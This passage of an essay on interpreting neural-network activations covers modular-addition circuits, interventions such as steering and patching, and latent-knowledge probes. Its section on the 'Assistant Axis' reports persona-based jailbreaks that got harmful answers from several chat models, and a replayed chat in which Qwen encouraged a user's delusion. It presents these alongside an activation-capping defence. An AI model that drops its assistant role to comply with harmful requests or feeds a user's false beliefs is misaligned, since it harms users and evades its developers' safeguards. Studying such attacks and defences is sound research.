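sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = 0 + 0.87 = 0.87

The number 4 lies at (−0.5, 0.87). To reach that point, the network has to multiply a value computed from one number by a value computed from the other. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies the information from a token by a weight that also depends on the tokens.

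The pizza method needs only addition to find the midpoint, (−0.43, −0.75). All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 also make 4, and their midpoints lie at 60 degrees, directly opposite the first midpoint at 240 degrees. So the network has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, since twice 60 degrees is also 120. Rectified linear units can do this approximately, because two of them can compute an absolute value and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. In our example, the difference between the absolute coordinates is 0.43 − 0.75 = −0.32. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61. The point (−0.32, 0.61) lies at about 117 degrees, which is closer to the angle for 4 than to the angle for any other number.

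This method has a weakness that the clock method does not. On a ring of 12, the numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 4 and 10. The first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2, but the network can't use the midpoint to distinguish the two sums. A ring of 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers are still difficult.

### What told the two methods apart

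A plot of the leading components of the embeddings would show a circle in either case, so Zhong and colleagues needed other evidence. They got it by comparing an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings in the leading components | Circles | Circles |
| Similarity of the gradients for the two numbers | 99.37% | 33.36% |
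| Independence of the right answer's score from *a* − *b* | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first six components | 91.4% | 100% |

A gradient measures how a small change in an embedding changes a score. If a network only adds the two embeddings, a change to one has the same effect as the same change to the other. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The gradients therefore suggest that the network with constant attention adds and the ordinary one multiplies.

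The scores differ too. For a possible answer *c*, the clock should give a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The pizza should give

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on *a* − *b*. In our small example, it is 0.87 for 7 + 9, 1 for 2 + 2 and 0 for 5 + 11. The constant-attention network showed this dependence clearly.

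Zhong and colleagues then ran a substitution test, keeping one pair of components, and so one circle, and discarding the rest of the embeddings. The constant-attention network then got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza method predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*, but its scores varied with *a* + *b*, which the clock formula doesn't predict.

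Some circles did very little. The constant-attention network had three such circles besides its main ones, and using these three alone, it got 16.7% of the sums right. Zhong and colleagues think they may have helped early in training, when they could make up for the weaknesses of the main circles. They were still clearly visible in the components of the finished network.

PCA helped Zhong and colleagues discover and test the two methods, but they couldn't distinguish between the methods with PCA alone. They also needed a formula for each method and a prediction that differed between the two.

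### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

Two papers by largely the same researchers have since questioned whether the two methods are different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out the same abstract procedure, a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

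A ring of 59 can't be split up in this way, because 59 is prime. But each circle still narrows down the answer, and adding the scores from several circles separates the right answer from the others more clearly than one circle does. Suppose that a network uses the clock's scores on circles with *k* = 17, 3 and 44, the values that Zhong and colleagues found in their constant-attention network. On the first circle, the number that is 7 places above the right answer sits next to it and scores 0.99, against 1 for the right answer. On the other two circles, that number scores −0.62 and 0.19, so its total is only 0.56, against 3 for the right answer.

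McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the size of the ring. They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. They accept that the circuits may differ greatly at a lower level, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their data differently. Such lower-level differences are compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found.

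Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues proposed. They look at the weighted sums that enter the first layer of rectified linear units after attention. Earlier work had found that each of these sums is close to

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

Here θₐ and θ_b are the positions of the two numbers on a circle, and φ and φ′ are shifts that the unit has learned. If the two shifts are equal, the sum becomes

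(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

Every unit that uses this circle then receives some mixture of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. PCA should find two components, with the points filling a disc. If the shifts are independent, there are four quantities, and the points should lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither condition allows the clock's arrangement, in which all pairs with the same sum share one point on a circle.

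Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two components accounted for over 99% of the variance in both networks, and both plots showed a disc. In a different design that receives the two embeddings side by side, four components each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. With constant or ordinary attention, this was usually a pair of equal or nearly equal numbers, as we would expect if φ and φ′ are equal.

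This is strong evidence against a pure clock in the ordinary network, because the clock and the pizza would produce different pictures at this point in the network. But it doesn't explain all the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. The gradients are perhaps the easier part to reconcile, because they describe what would happen if an embedding changed slightly, and two networks can respond differently to that even if their activations form the same disc for all 3,481 real inputs.

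The scores are harder to explain away because they come from real inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that the ordinary network's activations also depend on *a* − *b*, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza design. But the score for the right answer depended on *a* − *b* much less in one network than in the other. A disc that accounts for 99% of the variance may also leave out a small difference that later layers amplify. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the designs as "nearly the same" in a heading, which seems a fair summary of their results.

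### How freely can the hidden layer vary?

The networks in this dispute came from ordinary training. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, ask more generally which hidden layers a network could have and still solve a given task. They answer this exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer, by deriving a formula that describes all pairs of weight matrices that give the lowest possible error on the training data.

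We saw earlier that a network can rescale a hidden unit and undo the change in the readout. The formula covers this freedom and two others. The hidden layer may contain information that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout cancels or ignores it. The weights may also respond in any way to kinds of input that never occur in training.

Together these allow almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors. For example, Braun and colleagues took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged its hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. The network's outputs stayed the same, but its hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy.

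Some additional requirements take this freedom away and others don't:

| Requirement | Does it fix the distances between hidden vectors? |
|---|---|
| Lowest error on the training data | No |
| Lowest error on new data as well | No |
| Least possible disturbance from noise in the inputs | No |
| Least possible disturbance from noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest possible sum of squared weights | Yes |

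Errors on new data and the effects of noise in the inputs don't help because both depend only on the network's overall function. Two networks that give the same output for every input will get the same results on both tests, even if their hidden layers differ.

Noise in the weights is different. Large hidden activations magnify any error in the readout weights, and large readout weights magnify any error in the hidden activations. If the noise is set so that both layers matter equally, the average extra error is proportional to

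(mean squared length of the hidden vectors) + (squared length of the readout weights)

apart from a constant. The two-unit network whose output depends only on Y shows what this does:

| Network | Hidden vectors | Readout weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 + 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Unit 2 made ten times larger | 9 + 100 | 0.01 | 109.01 |
| Unit 1 switched off | 0 + 1 | 1 | 2 |

No network that computes Y can get below 2. The most robust network therefore has no trace of X in its hidden layer, and PCA would correctly attribute all of the variance to Y.

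The paper's most encouraging result for analysts is its theorem, which gives a reason to expect some hidden layers to reflect the task. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes in this direction. The theorem may also be relevant to NETtalk, whose performance hardly changed when Sejnowski and Rosenberg added noise to its weights. But the theorem applies to linear networks that minimize the effect of such noise, and a network can tolerate noise without minimizing its effect.

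Even the two favourable requirements don't generally lead to the same distances. The hidden layer reflects a mixture of the task and the statistics of the inputs if the weights are as small as possible, but reflects the training targets more directly if the network is as robust as possible to noise in its weights. The distances agree when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Braun and colleagues tested how well one network's hidden vectors could predict another's. The result depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

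They found that hidden activations in nonlinear networks can also change without changing the output. They trained a network with 1,024 rectified linear units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave the same answer for every image in the training set. Adding hidden units with outgoing weights of zero also leaves the function exactly as it was, but PCA and cluster analysis would include these units like any others.

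As in the linear case, adding noise to the weights exposed most of these changes. Networks with rescaled, useless or duplicated units got worse faster than the originals as the noise increased, although duplication had a smaller effect because some of the noise averaged out.

Braun and colleagues had to construct their elephants deliberately, so their results don't show how often ordinary training would mislead us. They say their analysis leaves open how a network might arrive at a particular solution.

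### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how far this separation can go. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the correct answer.

As a toy example, suppose we want to add 7 and 9 modulo 59, and we hide them by adding the secret random numbers 31 and 40, which gives 38 and 49. A computer without access to the secret numbers adds these and gets 87, which is 28 modulo 59. The secret numbers add up to 71, which is 12 modulo 59. Subtracting 12 from 28 gives 16, the right answer.

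If we draw new secret numbers for every sum, each encrypted number is equally likely to be any of the 59, whatever the original number was. Without the secret numbers, neither a plot of the encrypted numbers nor any other analysis would show the circle of the original ones. The toy version can only add, but full schemes can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications.

This is a thought experiment about what is possible, and Lampinen and colleagues did not train a network to do it. They note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks tend to have simpler internal states.

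### Predicting the picture first

We can also use theory to work out in advance what to look for. Suppose a machine has a hidden switch with two positions, left and right. At each step, it prints the letter for its current position with 80% probability and the other letter otherwise. The switch then flips with 10% probability.

Someone who knows these rules but can't see the switch starts out 50% confident that it is on the left. After one L, this rises to 80%. The switch may then flip, so before the next letter it falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A second L would raise it to 92%, and an R would lower it to 42%. These probabilities are called a belief state. Nothing else about the past helps to predict what the machine will print next.

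A network that predicts the letters well should therefore keep track of something equivalent to the belief state. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, belief states are points on a line when there are two positions and points in a triangle when there are three. We can calculate all the belief states from the rules before training a network.

Adam Shai and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). For one process with three hidden states, the theory predicts a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and found a linear projection of its activation vectors that reproduced the fractal. They also report that the activations contained information about the whole future of the sequence, beyond what is needed to predict the next symbol.

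They had to fit the projection to the predicted points, which is not quite the same as finding the fractal in the leading components. Bullinaria's experiments with random groups showed that an analyst can fit almost any labels if a layer has enough units. The result is convincing only if there are many more different sequences than units, or if the projection also works for sequences that were not used to fit it. The result also does not show by itself that later layers use the belief state.

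Still, a picture that researchers predicted is better evidence than one they labelled afterwards, because labelling components afterwards gives them many chances to find a match. If each of the 150 pairs of components and signals in the microprocessor study had an independent 1% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one match would be 78%, compared with 1% for a single match specified beforehand. A prediction can also fail, whereas an analyst who is free to choose the label can nearly always find one that fits reasonably well.

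A successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation if the alternatives don't make the same prediction. The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition both start from circles in the network's embeddings, so finding those circles couldn't help us choose between them. The disc in the next layer is more useful because only the pizza algorithm predicts it.

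## What happens when a component is changed inside the network?

An analyst can test whether the later layers use a component by changing it while the network runs and seeing what happens to the output. Elman never did this for the component that seemed to track whether the subject was singular or plural. Researchers now do it routinely with language models and call it an intervention.

### Adding a direction or removing it

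Write *h* for an activation vector and *v* for a direction of length 1. The two basic interventions are

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Steering moves the vector a distance α along *v*. Ablation sets the vector's position along *v* to zero, as Shea's notional lesioning would. Zero isn't always a neutral value. If all the real vectors lie between 10 and 12 along *v*, a vector at 0 is very unusual, and it makes more sense to set the position along *v* to the mean. After either change, the rest of the network runs as normal.

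In the two-unit network whose output depends on Y alone, adding −6 along the first component turns A, at (3, 1), into C, at (−3, 1), and the output stays the same. Adding −2 along the second component turns A into B and reverses the output. Removing the second component also changes the output, while removing the first does not.

The two tests support different conclusions. If adding *v* changes the output as predicted, a shift along *v* is enough to cause that change, but the network may normally produce it another way. If removing *v* destroys an ability, the ability depended on something along *v*. A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may use a second copy of the same information stored elsewhere.

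### Choosing a fair comparison

Adding almost any large enough vector to a language model's activations will change what it writes. An analyst who steers along *v* should therefore also steer with random vectors of the same length, to check that the effect doesn't come simply from damaging the model.

A random direction is a weak control for removing *v*. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so removing it takes away almost nothing. A fairer control is to remove other components that carry about as much variance as *v*.

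The altered vector should also resemble vectors that the network really produces. One way to check is to measure its distance from the mean *m* along each component, relative to the variance λⱼ of that component:

*d*² = Σⱼ [*v*ⱼ · (*h*′ − *m*)]² / λⱼ

In the two-unit network, all four real points have *d*² = 2. Moving A by 6 along the first component takes it to C, so *d*² is still 2. Moving A the same distance along the second component takes it to (3, −5), where *d*² is 1 + 25 = 26. So two moves of equal length can take the network very different distances from its normal states.

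### The main direction among 275 characters

A language model can write in the voice of almost any character. After the first stage of training, developers train it further to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions along which characters differ, then intervened on the main one. They used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

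Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. They also had 240 questions whose answers would depend on a person's character, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every instruction with every question gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully in role, partly in role or not in role at all. For each role, they averaged the middle layer's activation vectors over all tokens of the fully in-role answers, and separately over those of the partly in-role answers, leaving out any group with fewer than ten answers. They then applied PCA to the resulting 377 to 463 averages per model.

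The first component ran from roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end to evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second component matched well only between Qwen and Llama, and the third didn't match well between any two models.

Lu and colleagues then recorded the models answering the same questions as themselves rather than in a role. On the first component, these default answers lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range covered by the roles, compared with at least 27% from either end on the other nine of the top ten components. This is good evidence that the first component has something to do with being the assistant, because the default answers were not used to compute it.

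It took 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variance among averages, rather than among single answers. No later component can account for more than the first, so the first must account for at least 17.5% in the model that needed 4 and at least 3.7% in the model that needed 19. In 18,777 ordinary chat answers, the persona components together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

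### Steering along the axis

For most of their interventions, Lu and colleagues used a direction slightly different from the first component. They subtracted the average of all the fully in-role vectors from the average vector for default answers, and called this the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, an angle of less than about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two directions are not interchangeable.

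Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama took on both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. This fits the bards and ghosts at the far end of the component, but strong steering can also take a model outside its normal range, so the mystical prose is weaker evidence than the milder changes.

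Steering the models towards the assistant significantly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The 1,100 jailbreaks tested worked by giving the model a persona likely to comply. Before steering, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, while the same kinds of question without the persona got a harmful answer only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. In most cases, the steered models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

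A model's position on the axis also predicted harmful answers without steering. Lu and colleagues put a model into various roles, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further its first answer lay from the assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, as "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two lay at similar distances from the assistant.

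### Limiting the axis instead of pushing along it

A constant push affects every answer, including those that were fine already. Lu and colleagues therefore devised a conditional version, which they call activation capping:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If the vector's position along *v* is at or above the threshold τ, the minimum is 0 and the vector doesn't change. If the position is −1 and τ is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and brings the position up to 2.

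They set τ so that a quarter of the answers they had recorded earlier fell below it, and capped several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. This reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of machine mind. Qwen had encouraged this belief even after the user mentioned their family's worries. With capping, it responded more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

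The 60% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on the same jailbreaks and ability tests. All the jailbreaks relied on personas, so we can't tell how capping would affect those that don't. The main experiments also lack a comparison with a random direction of the same size. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since its abilities were unchanged and steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, but these results don't show how much this direction's effects differ from those of a random one.

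In an appendix, steering with the first component had similar effects to steering with the axis, but capping the component reduced harmful answers less than capping the axis did in both Qwen and Llama. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default answers did not lie at one end of it. PCA helped the researchers find the axis, but the more reliable direction came from a comparison they chose for its meaning.

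### A map that appears inside the model

Another set of experiments began with a PCA plot and led to a dispute about what it meant. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated a list of words by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, then gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. Nothing in the prompt described the grid.

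After enough words, the model assigned most of its probability to valid next steps. The researchers averaged each word's recent activation vectors in a late layer and applied PCA to the 16 averages. The words formed a slightly distorted grid in the plane of the first two components. Arranging the words on a ring instead produced a ring in the plot.

To measure this without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

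*E* = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

where *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy rose steeply, and Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

They also tested the components directly by moving the latest word's activation vector along the leading components to the average position for a different word. If the components work like coordinates on a map, the model should then predict neighbours of that other word. The table shows how often its top prediction was one of these neighbours.

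| Change to the activation vector | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| No change | 20% | 17% |

This effect is large, but Park and colleagues conclude cautiously that the components have "some" causal role and do not fully explain the predictions.

Another experiment put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared on the third and fourth. But the model's predictions changed to follow the new order.

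### Could simple copying explain the map?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that the model needs no map. Language models contain a well-known mechanism called an induction circuit. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. This always gives a valid answer on a random walk, because consecutive words are neighbours.

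The circuit has two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. An induction head then finds the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Arditi identified both kinds using repeated sequences of random tokens, then set the outputs of the strongest heads to zero.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words | Grid in the first two components |
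|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Switching off 32 random heads lowered the figure only to about 0.85. In the middle row, the map stayed intact even though the model lost most of its ability, so an intact map is not enough for good predictions.

To explain where the map comes from, Arditi built a toy model from 16 random vectors, one for each word. Their principal components showed no grid. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the first two components showed the grid clearly. Previous-token heads do something like this, since the token before a word on the walk is always one of its neighbours.

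We can calculate the effect exactly for eight words on a ring. Suppose that the random vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, as they nearly are in a large space. Before mixing, the seven components carry equal variance, so the first two carry 29%. After mixing, a pattern that goes round the ring *k* times has a variance proportional to

(1 + cos(2π*k*/8))²

This value is 2.91 for *k* = 1, compared with 1 for *k* = 2 and 0.09 for *k* = 3. The leading components are now the cosine and sine that complete one cycle. Together they account for 73% of the variance and place the words on a circle in the right order, although no part of the calculation uses the circle to predict anything.

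Arditi acknowledges that real heads do not simply add the previous token's vector to the current one. The toy model also can't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

### Removing the map

The blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether the model uses the map by removing it. Ransome ran ten walks with the same words in the same positions, took the first two components from each run, and combined these components into three directions that captured 93.3% of their variation. Removing these three directions lowered the probability the model gave to valid next words from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

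With the top 32 copying heads switched off, the model scored 28%. Removing the three directions as well lowered the score to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is a real part of how the copying heads contribute to the task, though not all of it.

I don't think the experiment can settle this. Removing three random directions out of 4,096 was bound to do little. More importantly, the three chosen directions are among those that best distinguish the 16 words, so removing them may make it harder for the model to recognise the current word, and a copying mechanism and a map both depend on recognising it. Park and colleagues' intervention has the same ambiguity, because moving a vector towards another word's average may make the model treat it as that word.

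### Two maps at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a mixture of walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two were equally common, both shapes appeared in the activations, in perpendicular subspaces. They expected copying to produce a single blend instead.

But neighbour mixing can produce two separate shapes. Suppose the same seven words lie on two rings, with each word's neighbours one place away on the first ring and two places away on the second. If we start from perpendicular vectors and add to each the average of its four neighbours, the first two components show the first ring and account for 61% of the variance, and the next two show the second ring and account for 31%. So two maps in perpendicular planes are not evidence against mixing.

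Their interventions go further than the plots. In one, called activation patching, they took the last token's activation vector from a grid prompt and put it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In the late layers, this transferred almost all of the model's preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours. However, the last token's vector in the final layer completely determines the prediction, so late patching is almost certain to work. The patch even made the model favour neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring prompt, but earlier layers could already have copied those neighbours from the grid prompt into the vector before it was moved.

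Steering provides better evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average vector for ring prompts from that for grid prompts, and added five times the difference to new ring prompts. This produced 45% of the full shift towards grid neighbours, and subtracting the same vector had the reverse effect. A random vector of the same length and a vector calculated after shuffling the "grid" and "ring" labels both had almost no effect. The shuffled control is especially useful because it uses the same data and procedure. The model therefore seems to carry some usable information about which kind of walk is in the prompt. But the steering vector was a difference between averages, so the experiment did not test the components in the plots.

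Another of their measurements doesn't fit the map account. In their version of the energy, lower values mean a better match to the graph. This energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the context grew, although they describe the ring as becoming clearer.

### A map that the model can't use elsewhere

If the map were a general model of the graph, it should help with other questions about the graph. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when continuing a walk, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The map was at least as accurate in the second case.

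We would expect this from copying. An induction head matches the current token to its earlier occurrences, and here the tokens that mark the start of the reply come between the last word of the walk and the answer.

In a second task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the one two places below it. On the 4 × 4 grid, they applied the rule to a new word correctly about 40% of the time. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the map largely "inert", meaning that analysts can detect it but the models don't use it for the task.

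The copying account therefore explains most of the results on this task. The leading components still have some effect, since removing them harmed performance somewhat. They may well carry information that the copying mechanism uses, without the model using their arrangement as a map.

### When an intervention creates its own pathway

Even a large, specific effect can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They were concerned with patching along a single direction, which replaces only the vector's position along *v* with its position for another input:

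*h*′ = *h* + [(*h*_other − *h*) · *v*]*v*

Suppose a network has three linear hidden units, with output weights of 0, 2 and 1. Units 1 and 3 both follow X, and unit 2 outputs 0 for every input. The network's answer therefore depends on X only through unit 3.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X absent | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| X present, patched from "absent" along *v* | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

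Here *v* lies halfway between the axes of units 1 and 2. Unit 1 carries information about X but has no influence on the output, and unit 2 never varies without the patch. Patching along *v* takes information about X from unit 1 and sends it through unit 2, a route the network never uses by itself. This reverses the output completely, as it would if *v* were the direction through which the network uses X.

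Removing *v* is just as misleading, because it makes the output 0 for both inputs. Comparing *v* with random directions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because most of them would have a smaller effect. Two other checks would reveal it. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone changes nothing, which is odd if *v* as a whole carries the answer. The patched vector also has a value of −1 on unit 2, which no real input produces.

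PCA gives some protection against this. A component that carries any variance can't include unit 2, because unit 2 has none. In this network the first component lies halfway between units 1 and 3, and patching along it changes the output through unit 3, as it should. The danger is greater when a program searches for the direction that changes the output most, because the search can combine a pathway the network doesn't normally use with information that doesn't normally affect the output.

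The protection disappears if the analyst changes the component too much. Suppose the next layer has a rectified linear unit that switches on only when the position along a component exceeds 5, and that real inputs never go beyond 3. Adding 6 to a position of 3 switches this unit on, and the output may change a lot. The effect would be real, but we wouldn't learn from it what the component does at its normal values.

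In a 2024 reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of the illusion also covers explanations that most people would find sensible, and that the illusions reported in practice came from how the directions were trained and tested. The first point has some merit. In the three-unit network, half of the first component lies along unit 1, which has no effect on the output, yet the component still correctly shows how X reaches the output. So an inactive part isn't enough to discredit a direction. But the patch through unit 2 is misleading under any definition, because it relies on a value that the network never produces.

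## Can a component be trusted to be the concept it is named after?

An intervention can show that a component affects a model's output, but the analyst still has to choose a name for it, and usually several names fit.

In Lu and colleagues' analysis of 275 characters, the first component ran from reviewers and consultants at one end to bards and ghosts at the other. "Assistant" is a reasonable name for the first end, but so are "plain prose" and "office work". The models' default answers also lay there, which fits "plain prose" as well as "assistant". Steering Qwen away from that end was more informative, because the model then introduced itself as a human software developer. We would expect this if the direction concerns being the assistant, but there is no obvious reason to expect it under the other two names.

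### Looking for what a model knows

The name matters most when people plan to rely on it. A language model that learned to imitate human text may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain enough information to identify the correct answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the correct answer from the activations without using labels for which answers were correct. Such a method would be useful for questions whose answers people can't check.

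The version that uses PCA works as follows:

1. Write out a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Record the activation vector at the last token of each version.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for the "No" vectors. This removes the average difference between the two words.
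4. For each question, subtract the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector.
5. Apply PCA to these differences and divide the questions at zero on the first component.

The two versions of a question are almost identical, except that one is true and the other false, so Burns and colleagues expected the main remaining difference to be related to truth. PCA can't determine which side of zero means "yes", so they tried both and kept the more accurate one. They also describe a way to choose the side without labels.

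Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that behaves like a probability. It turns the position of each vector along the direction into a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version, and minimises the average of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the method from setting both to 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

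Across ten datasets and five models, the first component gave the right answer 70.1% of the time and CCS 71.2%. The models' own answers, corrected for favouring one option, were right 67.2% of the time. A classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. These averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. In T0 the classifier reached 90.5% but the first component only 65.3%, so the information was present, but the first component mostly reflected something other than which answer was correct.

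Two further results seemed to support the name "truth". Burns and colleagues tested a CCS direction found from Amazon product reviews on other datasets, including ones that had nothing to do with reviews, and its accuracy averaged 71.8%. They also found that putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to have knowledge it didn't express. However, according to a footnote, it behaved much the same when the answers at the start were correct, so the prompts may have confused it just because they were unusual.

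### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the conditions behind CCS, even if it is unrelated to truth. For example, *p*⁺ could be 1 and *p*⁻ could be 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Both terms of the formula would then be zero, the best possible score, although the "probabilities" have nothing to do with the answers.

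The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a property in a real model, so they tested this. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. In the modified version, they randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then applied PCA and k-means with two clusters to the differences between the two vectors in each pair, and CCS to the two vectors separately, with 50 random starts for each method.

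PCA, k-means and CCS all separated positive from negative reviews well with the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, with the extra words. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. Many CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy and others did not, even though the runs differed only in their random starting values.

Subtracting one vector from another removes anything that adds the same amount to both. The extra word was the same in both versions of a prompt but still affected the result, so the gap between the "positive" and "negative" vectors must have depended on that final word. This is plausible because the vectors came from the last token, which belonged to that word.

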